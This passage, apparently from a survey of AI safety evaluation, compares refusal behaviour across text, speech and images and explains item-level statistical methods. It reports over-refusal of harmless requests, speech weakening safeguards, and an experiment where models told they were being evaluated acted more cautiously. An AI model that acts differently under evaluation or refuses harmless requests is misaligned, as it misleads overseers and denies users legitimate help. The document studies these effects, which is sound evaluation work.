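| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7 | 26.8 | 40.5 | 40.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8 | 36.5 | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6 | 16.9 | 13.6 | 25.2 |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7 | 16.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |

Training on each dataset reduced harmful replies in every format. None of the datasets contained sound, but training on images and text still cut harmful replies to partly spoken requests from 50% to 17%. The scores in the four formats therefore seem to share a cause.

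Pan and colleagues emphasise that the benefit is largest in the format used for training. They measure it as the share of the possible improvement in Safety-score that the model achieved. Training on HH-Harmless produced 48% of the possible improvement in text, 37% with speech and about 25% with images. On the θ scale of item response theory, if every item has a discrimination of 1, the gains from HH-Harmless are almost equal, at 1.1 in text, 1.0 with speech and 0.9 with images. The gains from PKU-SafeRLHF are 0.8 in text but only about 0.5 in the other formats. How well text training carries over therefore depends on both the dataset and the scale.

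The experiment used one small model, and training may also have changed which replies the judge counted as showing understanding. Still, the result makes it less likely that the speech and image versions measure something unrelated to the text version.

### Matched text and speech

Aloufi and colleagues compared text and speech without splitting the request. They took 1,400 harmful requests, 100 in each of 14 categories, and gave each to Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal in both formats. They dropped the requests that the model had not understood. A judge model sorted the remaining replies into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings, and plainly harmful answers. The last two kinds counted as unsafe.

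On speech inputs, Phi-4 refused 50.0% of requests and gave unsafe replies to 9.9%, while Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2% and gave unsafe replies to 11.4%. About 40% of each model's replies were neither refusals nor unsafe. In some categories, refusal rates were a poor predictor of unsafe replies. On controversial topics, for example, Phi-4 refused 10% of requests but gave unsafe replies to only 1%.

Aloufi and colleagues also report a "cross-modal safety inconsistency" of 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. They define it as the relative loss of safety in moving from text to audio, but this definition doesn't specify which rate they compared. If 31% is a relative increase in unsafe replies, Qwen2-Audio's rate would have been about 8.7% in text, less than 3 percentage points lower than in speech. If it is a relative fall in refusals, the model would have refused 67% of the typed requests, 21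 points more than in speech. Speech seems to have weakened safety in both models, but the size of the effect is unclear.

Aloufi and colleagues argue that such results depend on how a system handles sound. Cascaded systems transcribe speech first, while others feed sound, or a compressed code for it, directly into the language model. In a cascaded system, the language model receives text either way, so if everything else is the same, any gap between speech and text results comes from the transcription. Researchers can check this by entering the transcript as text. A system that processes sound directly might recognize every word correctly and still be less likely to refuse.

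The experiment does not test this argument, because both models process sound directly. Aloufi and colleagues attribute the difference between them to the component that connects the sound to the language model, but the two also differ in training and in their underlying language models. The way researchers run a model can also determine which type of system they test. In a later study of nine audio models, the researchers had Audio Flamingo 3 transcribe each request before answering it, because it otherwise tended to describe the recording.

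### Recordings of human voices

The experiments above used synthetic voices, which are cheap and easy to keep the same across requests. *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi et al., 2026) used human recordings instead. For its benchmark, RedVox, 52 researchers recorded requests in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They either asked for help with something dangerous or illegal, or invited the model to agree with a stereotype.

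Only half of the participants agreed to have their recordings released, and in a questionnaire afterwards, 61.5% said they were uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. The public version has 26 voices and produces almost the same ranking of models as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models with three kinds of input. In the first, a person speaks the harmful content and a typed question follows, such as "Do you think this statement might be true?" In the second, the whole request is typed and comes with a recording of silence or background noise. The third is the typed request alone.

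Spoken content generally led to the most unsafe or controversial replies, at 10% to 44% depending on the model. Most of the open models were safest with text alone, less safe with silence or noise, and least safe with speech. For Voxtral, adding audio without speech increased unsafe or controversial replies by up to 20%. The typed words were the same, so this resembles the effect of adding a blank image to a typed request.

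These results show that weaker safety with speech also occurs with human voices, but measuring how much difference a synthetic voice makes would require a synthetic version of the same recordings. The spoken requests also put the harmful content in the recording and the question in text. Savoldi and colleagues split them this way because models often misunderstand instructions given only in speech, and they acknowledge that this adds another difference between the formats.

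The split between speech and text in RedVox's requests may explain why speech looks worse there than in *Omni-SafetyBench*, where wholly spoken requests scored about the same as typed ones. Safety was weaker in both benchmarks when the request was part speech and part text. A version of RedVox with the question spoken as well would help settle whether the split is the cause, provided the models could follow the spoken request.

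Human recordings also allow comparisons between speakers. In the full English set, which includes native and non-native speakers, five of the eight models responded similarly to both groups. The largest difference was in GPT-realtime-2, which misunderstood non-native speakers more often and gave them more harmless but irrelevant replies. There were no systematic differences between men and women. Language mattered more, since 5.1% of replies were unsafe in English and 10.0% in the other four languages. A gap between text and speech measured in English may therefore not hold in other languages.

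### Requests the model did not understand

Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 10 of 100 typed requests and to 10 of the same 100 requests in speech. Its unsafe response rate is 10% in both formats. But if it understood all the typed requests and only 50 of the spoken ones, including the 10 that drew harmful replies, its rate among the requests it understood is 10% for text and 20% for speech. Comparing rates across all requests suits a claim about the product, while comparing them across understood requests suits a claim about whether safety training carries over to speech.

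The second comparison depends on how researchers decide what the model understood. Pan and colleagues use a judge that reads the original request and the model's reply, rather than asking the model a separate question. The judge counts the request as understood if the reply follows the instruction or refuses for safety reasons, but not if the reply is irrelevant or merely repeats the request. Aloufi and colleagues use a similar rule.

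Counting refusals as understanding can give a high score to a model that understands nothing. If a model understands none of 100 recordings, refuses 40 of them out of habit and gives irrelevant answers to the other 60, the judge will probably discard the 60 and keep the 40. The model then has a refusal rate of 100%, no harmful replies and a perfect Safety-score of 1. The judge's decisions about understanding are also less reliable than its other labels. They matched human annotators' decisions 89% to 93% of the time, compared with at least 99% for refusals.

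Pan and colleagues exclude any result where the model understood fewer than 20% of the requests. This removed the video-only results of all six open models, so their single-modality averages cover three formats, while the Gemini models' averages cover four. A result based on a quarter of the requests would still be included, though it might describe only the easiest ones.

Researchers can test comprehension with a separate task instead of inferring it from refusals. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with translated text in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, and also explained why even a good comprehension check can mislead. They translated either the instruction in a harmful request, such as "write a script", or the harmful part, such as "exploit vulnerabilities", and left the rest in English. In both Spanish and Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 5.3 percentage points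 more often when the instruction was translated than when the harmful part was.

Zhou and colleagues then asked Gemini to identify the instruction and the harmful part of each prompt. It identified both in 70.4% of 2,693 prompts. When they kept only the requests Gemini had understood in both versions being compared, the difference became 4.6 points in Spanish, based on 130 requests, and 6.0 points in Chinese, based on 133. They treat these as secondary results because translation affects what the model understands, so discarding misunderstood requests leaves a different set from the original. Statisticians call this conditioning on a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the experiment itself has changed.

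With speech, as with pictures, a model can look more cautious than it is if it understands only the simple, obviously harmful requests. Comparing only the requests it understood in both formats removes this false difference between them, but the result then covers only simple requests. It doesn't show how the model would respond to subtle spoken requests if it could understand them, and the danger may come from those.

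The restriction changed each of Zhou and colleagues' estimates by less than one point, well within the margin of error. In their earlier pilot study, however, a similar restriction cut an effect on unsafe replies from 7.2 to 3.8 points, so researchers cannot assume that it is harmless. It is sensible to report the rate over all requests, the share that the model understood, and the rate over those it understood in both formats.

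Researchers can also calculate how much the misunderstood requests could matter. In the example with 50 misunderstood recordings, the model gave harmful replies to 10 of the 100. If it had understood every recording, it would have given between 10 and 60 harmful replies, assuming that its other replies stayed the same. The conditional rate of 20% is the estimate if the model would have given harmful replies to the misunderstood requests as often as to the rest.

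Savoldi and colleagues label a reply "safe by accident" if it is harmless only because the model misunderstood the request. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate of the eight models, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its replies were safe by accident. If it had understood every request, its unsafe rate could have been as high as 11%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an unsafe rate of 2.6%. To match that, GPT-realtime-2 would have had to give unsafe replies to about 15% of the requests it misunderstood, had it understood them. It gave unsafe replies to only 1.2% of the requests it did understand, so its lead over Gemini is probably real.

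### Harmless requests as a control

A model that processes speech poorly may refuse a request because its interpretation is uncertain, or because it has recognized one alarming word. Harmless requests in the same format help reveal this. *SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) used a synthetic voice to read 100 harmful requests and 100 related harmless ones in each of five European languages. One pair consists of a request for instructions for hacking into a company's network and a question about how security testers assess such networks. The table shows how often nine models refused.

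| Model | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.1 | 22.5 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 3n | 95.0 | 39.4 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 94.6 | 19.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 11.6 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 89.4 | 17.4 | 72.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 75.0 | 12.0 | 63.0 |
| SALMoNN | 72.0 | 61.8 | 10.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 66.4 | 35.0 | 31.4 |
| Voxtral | 51.4 | 2.0 | 49.4 |

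SALMoNN refused considerably more harmful requests than Voxtral, but it also refused most of the harmless ones, so whether a request was harmful made little difference to its refusals. Subtracting refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones ranks Voxtral as safer than SALMoNN and moves Gemma 3n from second place to sixth.

Other tests suggest that SALMoNN understood little of the speech it was given. When Ceccatelli and colleagues asked it to transcribe recordings, its output scored 3.8% for overlap with the words spoken, compared with 97.8% for Gemini. The low score may be partly due to SALMoNN not following the instruction to transcribe, since it picked the correct topic of a recording from seven options 54% of the time. A model that identifies the topic but misses the details might well refuse both the question about hacking and the one about security testing. Ceccatelli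 and colleagues also count an empty reply as a refusal, so a failure to process the recording can be mistaken for caution.

The difference between a model's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests measures how well it tells the two apart, not how cautious it is overall. Voxtral's larger difference therefore does not make it the safer model to release. It complied with 46.8% of the harmful requests, while SALMoNN complied with 24.8%.

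The ranking also depends on the scale used for the subtraction. Voxtral ranks seventh in the table's last column but fourth on the θ scale, where the step from 2% to 12% is much larger than the step from 50% to 60%. It ranks above SALMoNN either way, but finer comparisons between models are less reliable.

To compare formats, researchers would need to test harmless requests in text as well. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones in text, and 95% and 50% in speech. Judged on harmful requests alone, the model seems slightly safer in speech. But the gap between the two refusal rates falls from 80 points in text to 45 in speech, which suggests that the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in speech and refuses more of both.

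### When background sound changes the request

A harmless control normally uses different words from the harmful request. In speech, the words can stay the same while the background changes what they mean. For example, a question about how to break down a door is worrying with no background noise, but less so with a fire alarm and people shouting for help.

In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) built a test of over-refusal on this idea. They took soundtracks from generated videos of 50 scenes, such as emergencies, farms, sports and games, and combined each with ten spoken requests that sound harmful by themselves. Varying the speaker's gender, emotion and speed brought the total to 3,000 recordings. Three people checked a sample of 50. By majority vote, they judged 92.0% of the requests harmful without the background and 95.3% of the recordings harmless with it.

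The 12 models refused between 17.8% (Qwen2-Audio) and 66.2% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) of the harmless recordings. The published scores imply that these two models each refused roughly 83% of the speech without the background, so a test with speech alone would not have shown the difference between them.

Qwen2-Audio may have refused less often because the background sound interfered with the speech, rather than because the model understands background sound better. A model that cannot make out the request may give a harmless, irrelevant answer, which does not count as a refusal. Playing the same speech over unrelated noise would distinguish between these explanations. If refusals fell just as much, the model would not be using the meaning of the background sound.

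Yang and colleagues found that over-refusal fell in every model when they added a written description of the background. They conclude that models make too little use of the sound when deciding whether to refuse. But the description also gives the model information it might not have been able to extract from the recording, so the fall could reflect difficulty recognizing the sound as well as a failure to use it.

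In another, more informative experiment, they told three models to analyse the background and the request together before answering, without describing the sound to them. GPT-Audio's over-refusal fell from 43% to 18%, and the other two models also improved by more than 20 points. The models could evidently detect more in the audio than they normally used when answering. GPT-4o-Audio showed a similar gap in VoxSafeBench, where it detected background speech far more often than it acted on it. However, an instruction to consider the context could make a model more lenient towards harmful speech, so researchers should test the instruction on both harmless and harmful recordings.

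An ordinary transcript of a recording in *AOR-Bench* contains the alarming request without the sounds that make it harmless, so a model should often refuse the transcript and answer the recording. In a cascaded system that transcribes only the words, the language model may therefore be right to refuse what it receives, even though the product as a whole has refused a harmless request. To make a fair text version, researchers would have to describe the background sounds in the transcript and check that readers understand it as listeners understand the recording.

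The speaker's voice can also affect the results. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of the recordings with a male voice and 41.8% of those with a female voice. The speaker's emotion and speed affected some models too, but in no consistent direction. A gap between text and speech measured with a single synthetic voice could therefore be several points larger or smaller with another voice.

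## Item-by-item statistical studies of AI benchmarks

A benchmark's average refusal rate can stay the same in a new format even if many individual requests become easier or harder to refuse. Analysts can look for such changes by taking models with similar overall scores and comparing their responses to each request. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have done this for a safety benchmark converted from text to images, speech or video. Researchers have used item-by-item methods to compare models from different developers, translations of the same questions, and reasoning questions with the image or the text removed.

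### The Mantel-Haenszel procedure

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure is a standard test for differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose 30 models take a safety test in text and another 30 take it in audio. The analyst sorts the models into bands by a matching score, usually their total on the test. For each request, the analyst then counts the refusals in each band, separately for text and audio. The table shows one request, with ten models per format in each band.

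| Band | Refused in text | Refused in audio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Middle | 7 | 5 | 2.33 |
| High | 9 | 8 | 2.25 |

The odds of refusal are the number of refusals divided by the number of other replies. In the low band they are 4/6 in text and 2/8 in audio, which gives a ratio of 2.67. The procedure combines the bands into a common odds ratio:

OR = Σ(AD / N) / Σ(BC / N)

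In each band, A models refused in text and B did not, C refused in audio and D did not, and N is the total. Here N is 20 in every band, so it cancels out:

OR = (4×8 + 7×5 + 9×2) / (6×2 + 3×5 + 1×8) = 85 / 35 = 2.43

Among models with similar overall scores, the odds of refusing this request are therefore about 2.4 times as high in text as in audio.

The testing industry often puts this ratio on the delta scale by multiplying its natural logarithm by −2.35. The result here is −2.09, where the minus sign means the request is harder to refuse in audio. Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, classes DIF as large if the absolute delta value is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) covers such rules and the sample sizes they need.

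The example meets the first condition but not the second. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.7 to 8.0, so chance could easily explain the difference. If the percentages stayed the same, it would take about 55 models per form to detect any DIF and about 140 to meet the ETS rule for large DIF.

Another method, standardisation, averages the differences between the percentages in each band. Dorans (2017) covers it in *Contributions to the Quantitative Assessment of Item, Test, and Score Fairness*. In the example, refusals are 20, 20 and 10 percentage points lower in audio, an average of about 17. This average is easier to interpret than an odds ratio, but percentage differences shrink near the top of the scale. The difference in the high band is half that in the low band, although their odds ratios are similar.

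Testing every request separately also produces false positives. At the usual 5% level, a benchmark of 400 requests would yield about 20 flags even if no request had DIF. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study from the testing organisation ACT, tested the Mantel-Haenszel procedure in simulations and found about the expected rate of false positives. When an analyst flags only about 5% of items, a sizeable share of those flags may therefore be false positives.

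### Choosing a matching score

The matching score determines what kind of change the analysis can detect. In the example, the audio models are sorted into bands by their audio scores. A drop shared by every request would lower those scores too, so the procedure would find no DIF. If the same models took both forms and the analyst matched them on their text scores, the same drop would appear as DIF in every request.

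An experiment with text benchmarks shows that a change in a model's behavior can be harder to detect when it affects every request. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. They then checked whether each model's pattern of passes and failures was plausible for its overall score, using a cutoff that flags 10% of ordinary models. The check flagged 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to the model's weakest category of harm, but only 35% when it applied to every request.

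Comparing a model's new θ (its estimated level on the underlying trait) with an earlier estimate detected 84% of the runs in which the instruction applied to every request. In a format comparison, the model's text score is the closest equivalent to that earlier estimate. Comparing against it would reveal a shared drop but not its cause.

Requests with DIF also distort the matching score. Suppose 5 of 20 requests become harder by 1 on the θ scale and the other 15 do not change. If all the requests have equal discrimination, the models' estimated θ falls by about 0.25. The five affected requests then seem only 0.75 harder, and the other 15 seem 0.25 easier. Analysts usually deal with this by removing the flagged requests from the matching score and repeating the analysis, or by matching only on anchor items. Both methods depend on finding requests whose difficulty did not change.

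### Logistic regression

Logistic regression avoids sorting models into bands. For each request, the analyst fits:

log odds of refusal = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂G + β₃θG

G is 0 for text and 1 for audio. If β₂ differs from zero and β₃ does not, the DIF is uniform, which means audio changes the log odds of refusal by the same amount for every model. In the worked example, β₂ would be about −0.9 and β₃ close to zero. If β₃ differs from zero, the effect of audio depends on how cautious the model is.

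The Mantel-Haenszel procedure can miss this second kind of DIF. Suppose each band has 10 models, and 2, 5 and 8 of them in the low, middle and high bands refuse a request in text, while 4, 5 and 6 refuse it in audio. The common odds ratio is 69/69, or exactly 1, although audio doubles refusals in the low band and reduces them by a quarter in the high band. The regression would detect this pattern, given enough models.

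### When the same models take both forms

Both methods assume that the two groups are independent, but researchers usually give parallel forms to the same models. Suppose the worked example used the same 30 models in text and audio, with 20 refusing the request in text and 15 in audio. The p-value then depends on how many models changed their answer, which can't be determined from these totals. If five models refused only in text and none only in audio, an exact paired test gives p = 0.06. If ten refused only in text and five only in audio, it gives p = 0.30.

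McNemar's test, a paired test, uses only the models that changed their answer. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) applies tests of this kind to questionnaires in Chinese and English to find items that models fail to answer more often in one language. It does not treat the results as conventional differential item functioning (DIF), because the tests do not adjust for an underlying trait. The same caution would apply to a safety test. If models refused every request less often in audio, McNemar's test could flag every request.

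A mixed model can separate the change in one request from the change in the others. One version is:

log odds of refusal = θₘ − bⱼ + vₘⱼ + G(d + dⱼ + uₘ)

Here θₘ is the caution of model m and bⱼ is the difficulty of request j, both in text. The term vₘⱼ covers anything specific to that pairing of model and request in both formats, such as extra training on forged documents. The bracketed terms apply only in audio. They are a change shared by all requests and models (d), a further change for request j (dⱼ), which is the DIF, and a further change for model m (uₘ). The responses alone do not show what causes d.

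### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues applied several of these methods to HarmBench, using published results from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard for 81 models and 398 written requests. Of these, 199 are plain requests for harmful help, 99 come with a longer passage of context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. Two judge models rated each reply, and a reply passed only if both gave it full marks.

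They first asked whether a single trait could explain which AI models passed which requests. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the responses, used them to predict the rest, and measured the error with log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the actual result. The best statistical model with one trait had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with a separate trait for each of the three types of request. These correspond to typical probabilities of 72% and 77% for the actual result. Predicting the average pass rate every time would give 53%.

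The three-trait model did better in all five random splits of the data. It also did better when all the requests had the same discrimination, scoring 0.263 against 0.330 (lower is better). The ordinary one-trait, two-parameter model scored much worse, at 0.470, even though it includes the equal-discrimination model as a special case. It also fitted worse on the responses used to estimate it, which suggests that the fitting procedure did not find good parameter values. Stewart and colleagues were therefore right to use a stronger one-trait model for the main comparison.

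Much of the difference comes from the copyright requests. The traits for plain and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but the copyright trait correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues point out that reproducing a protected text depends largely on whether the model memorised it in training. Without the copyright requests, using two traits instead of one reduced the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. The other requests therefore come much closer to measuring a single attribute, but don't quite do so.

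Stewart and colleagues then used the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three score bands. To set a strict threshold, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses without DIF and recorded the largest value in each. When they matched models on the single HarmBench score, 13 requests exceeded the threshold. When they matched models separately within each type of request, only one did.

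Some differences between developers may remain. At a looser threshold, which each request has a 5% chance of exceeding by luck, the number of flagged requests fell from 94 to 50, still more than the roughly 20 expected by chance. Stewart and colleagues also warn that the scores for each type of request are calculated from the same requests being tested, so matching on those scores can hide real differences between developers.

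Two groups of models can differ in their average scores without any DIF. In the audit, closed models passed 77.6% of the requests and open models 50.7%, but no request exceeded the strict threshold for DIF when Stewart and colleagues compared the two groups. The gap was consistent with closed models having a higher θ.

### Mixed constructs before conversion

A score that combines several attributes can create the appearance of differential item functioning (DIF). Two developers' models may have the same HarmBench total, one by refusing more copyright requests and the other by refusing more plain ones. An analyst who matches them on the total will find that they differ on many individual requests, even if every request measures its own attribute equally well for both developers.

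Leaving out some types of request can change a benchmark's overall score even before anyone converts the text to another format. Suppose a model passes 90% of HarmBench's plain requests, 80% of the contextual ones and 40% of the copyright ones, for an overall score of 75%. If the designers of an audio version leave out the copyright requests, the model's score rises to 87% without any change in its behaviour. Even if they keep all the requests, long passages may be difficult to follow in speech, in which case the drop in the overall score will depend on how many contextual requests the benchmark contains. Researchers should therefore compare text with audio separately for each type of request.

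Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a larger analysis across benchmarks. They tested up to 192 models on eight text benchmarks and found that three factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation in scores. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both consist of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

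If converting the prompts to another format changes only how strict models are, scores on HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard should move in opposite directions. Both scores could fall if the conversion makes harm harder to recognise.

### Translated questions

Translation is a useful comparison for simple conversions, such as reading a request aloud, because both are meant to keep the content the same. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested about 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters on two translated benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The version of Global MMLU it used has 400 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects in seven languages.

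One study estimated the difficulty of each question separately in each language and used anchor questions to put the estimates on a common scale. It then tested whether each remaining question was harder or easier than in English, a difference called differential item functioning (DIF). On average, 48.3% of MGSM questions and 31.8% of MMLU questions had significant DIF. The MMLU rate ranged from 21% in Spanish to 69% in Swahili.

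Item difficulty was much more consistent across languages than item discrimination. On MGSM, the correlation between two languages averaged about 0.50 for difficulty and 0.10 for discrimination. The low correlation for discrimination could have been due to noise, since 102 models are too few to estimate it well. To check, Dhar and colleagues split the models into random halves and compared the two halves' discrimination estimates within each language. These correlated at 0.61, so noise explains only part of the disagreement between languages.

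A question that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore separate them poorly in another language. If the same is true of safety requests in different formats, a test for uniform DIF alone would miss many of the changes. The logistic regression in the HarmBench audit had no β₃ term, so it tested only for uniform DIF.

The DIF rates depend on a questionable choice of anchors. Dhar and colleagues ranked the questions by difficulty in each language and used the quarter whose ranks varied least as anchors. They say this avoids assuming that models are equally able in every language, but it requires assuming instead that the anchors as a group did not become harder. Ranks, like the correlation in the PISA trial, stay the same when every question becomes harder by the same amount.

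Choosing anchors from the same responses also makes the other questions look less stable, because some questions become anchors by luck, while some whose ranks were unstable only by chance stay in the tested set. The published rates also exclude the anchors from the total. On MGSM, the rate of 48.3% represents about 90 of the 187 tested questions, which would be 36% of all 250 if none of the anchors had DIF.

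Using ranks may also favour poor anchors. The easiest and hardest questions can each change rank in only one direction, so very easy and very hard questions will often have stable ranks. Their difficulty is also the hardest to estimate, because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong.

Researchers could reduce the effect of luck by using half of the models to choose anchors and the other half to test for DIF. This would not reveal a change shared by all the anchors. For a converted safety benchmark, researchers would do better to choose anchors before seeing any refusals, from requests that human readers consider unchanged and that models can repeat accurately in both formats.

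A higher DIF rate does not necessarily mean larger changes in difficulty. Dhar and colleagues conclude that science questions carry over best across languages because their order of difficulty is more stable. Yet 45% of the questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics had significant DIF, compared with 24% in the humanities. This may be because models' answers to the technical questions varied more, which would make the questions' difficulty easier to estimate and small changes easier to detect.

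### Separating image ability from text ability

Ordinary item response theory gives each AI model one ability, whatever kind of input it receives. Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, divide ability into four parts: a base, a part for images, a part for text, and a joint part for combining them. They divide the difficulty of each question in the same way. Their main method is called M3IRT, and the simpler version, M2IRT, uses these equations:

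θ = θ_base + I·θ_image + T·θ_text + I·T·θ_joint

b = b_base − I·b_image − T·b_text − I·T·b_joint

I is 1 if the AI model receives the image and 0 otherwise, and T is defined the same way for the text. The chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), as in the two-parameter model. The discrimination a is also divided into four parts. M3IRT treats the four parts as separate dimensions.

The equation subtracts b_image from the difficulty, so despite its name, b_image measures how much the image helps. Likewise, a question with a high b_joint becomes much easier when the model has both inputs.

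Suppose a model has a base ability of 0.5 and gains 0.5 from an image, 1 from text and 1 from having both. A question has a base difficulty of 3, which falls by 0.5 with the image, by 1 with the text and by a further 1.5 with both. If the discrimination is always 1, the results are:

| Input | Ability | Difficulty | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 3.0 | 8% |
| Image only | 1.0 | 2.5 | 18% |
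| Text only | 1.5 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Both | 3.0 | 0.0 | 95% |

Uebayashi and colleagues tested 24 vision-language models on three visual reasoning benchmarks, MMMU, MathVista and SEED-Bench, using all four kinds of input. One model was no longer available for SEED-Bench. On MMMU, the best model had high joint ability, while the next two had strong text ability and little joint ability. A ranking by total score would not show this difference.

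To test the method, the researchers added faulty questions, made by swapping in images or text from other questions, until these made up half of each benchmark. They then checked whether the method could choose a small set of questions that kept the original ranking of the models. On MMMU, M2IRT needed only 3% of the questions to reach a rank correlation of 0.9 with the original ranking. When the researchers' methods selected half of the questions, only 24% of the selected questions were faulty.

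The estimates describe what these AI models need to answer a question, which may not be what a person needs. Nine crowd workers answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both. The correlation between b_joint and the workers' gain from having both inputs was 0.35 on SEED-Bench, 0.08 on MMMU and −0.16 on MathVista. The MMMU and MathVista correlations are not very informative, because the workers often disagreed and answered only 41% of the MMMU questions and 23% of the MathVista questions correctly.

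M3IRT also does not separate a harder test from weaker models. In the M2IRT equations, θ_image and b_image affect the answer only through their sum, so the predictions would be the same if every model were 0.3 worse with images and every image helped by 0.3 more. The data can show which models use images better than others, but the models' average ability with images depends on other assumptions, such as the limits Uebayashi and colleagues place on each part.

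### Applying M3IRT to refusals

Researchers would have to change M3IRT considerably before applying it to a safety benchmark. A multiple-choice question has the same correct answer whether the model receives the image, the text or both, but the right response to a request can depend on which parts are present. For example, a typed instruction to write the kind of document shown in an image is harmless by itself but may be harmful with an image of a forged doctor's note. A model would be right to answer the instruction alone and refuse it with that image. Researchers would therefore need to model the chance of refusal instead of the chance of a correct answer, and record separately which combinations are harmful.

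The four parts would also have to be allowed to take negative values. Uebayashi and colleagues do not allow this, which makes sense if an image provides information that helps to answer a question. But an image can make a refusal more or less likely, as it did in the factorial experiment by Li and colleagues.

That experiment's design already covers much of what is needed, since it combines harmful and harmless text with several kinds of image. An M3IRT-style analysis could estimate how strongly each model responds to harm in the text, harm in the image and the mere presence of an image. It would also need comprehension checks to tell whether a model was less cautious or had misread the input. With only ten models, estimates for individual requests would be very imprecise.

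### Using the content of the questions

Studies can learn more from a small number of models by adding information about the questions. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this with SRCoD, a method that builds on M3IRT. Before using any models' answers, SRCoD estimates whether the information needed to answer a question is mainly in the image, mainly in the text, in both separately, or only in their combination. For example, one question asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with the state highlighted. SRCoD puts it in the "both separately" group because the image and the text each identify the state.

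SRCoD then fits a response model like M3IRT's and penalises results that differ from the first estimate, which is based on content. The penalty is larger when that estimate clearly points to one group, and it disappears when the four groups look about equally likely. Models' answers can therefore override the first estimate.

Zhang and colleagues compared the results with human labels for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. On average, SRCoD put 61.3% of the questions in the right group, compared with 55.8% for M3IRT and 25% for random guessing. It also kept more of its accuracy than M3IRT when the researchers reduced the pool to between 4 and 12 models. The improvement is worthwhile, but SRCoD still misclassifies nearly four in ten questions. Zhang and colleagues also note that its results depend on the models in the pool. For instance, if those models understand molecular diagrams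 poorly, SRCoD may overestimate how much a question depends on combining the image with the text.

A safety version of SRCoD could start from human judgments of where the harm lies. Palaskar and colleagues have already collected separate ratings of the image, the text and the combination for more than 8,000 pairs. But SRCoD's first estimate uses the correct answer to each question, which harmful requests don't have, so researchers would have to replace that step.

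Prior information can also hide the effect researchers are looking for. If they start by assuming that a spoken request works the same way as the written one, and they have few models, the results may just reflect that assumption. They should report results with and without the assumption.

### Small pools of related models

The speech experiments by Pan, Aloufi, Savoldi, Ceccatelli, Yang and their colleagues each used between two and twelve models, far fewer than the 140 per form that the worked example would need to meet the ETS rule. A paired design needs fewer models, but ten would still be too few to give reliable results for individual requests.

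*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) uses a larger pool, analysing how 29 models answered 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It also concludes that its sample of models is too small and non-random for formal tests of invariance across model families.

Estimates of discrimination are particularly unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves, found the 25 most discriminating items in one half, and estimated those items' discrimination again in the other. On HarmBench, the items kept only 38% of their original discrimination. Adding assumptions about plausible values to the statistical model raised this to 76%. Without such assumptions, researchers comparing text and images could easily mistake chance variation in discrimination for non-uniform DIF.

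The effective pool is even smaller because some of the models are related. The 11 Anthropic models in the HarmBench audit include Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 twice each, with and without extended reasoning. Stewart and colleagues note that such similarities may have inflated the number of requests that appeared to show DIF between developers.

Running each model many times would show how consistently it responds to a request, but it would not add respondents. Suppose one model refuses a request in 90 of 100 text runs and 40 of 100 audio runs. That would be strong evidence that audio changes how that model responds, but very weak evidence about other models.

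With a small pool of models, testing groups of requests is more realistic than testing individual ones. Researchers could decide in advance to compare requests that depend on an abstract idea, such as forgery, with those about a visible object. With 100 requests in each group, each model would give 100 answers per group in each format, enough to estimate fairly precisely how much more the results for the first group changed between formats. Researchers could then check whether the difference appeared in most of the models or only in one developer's. They could not identify individual faulty requests this way, but ten models are too few to do that reliably anyway.

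### Requests that nearly every model refuses

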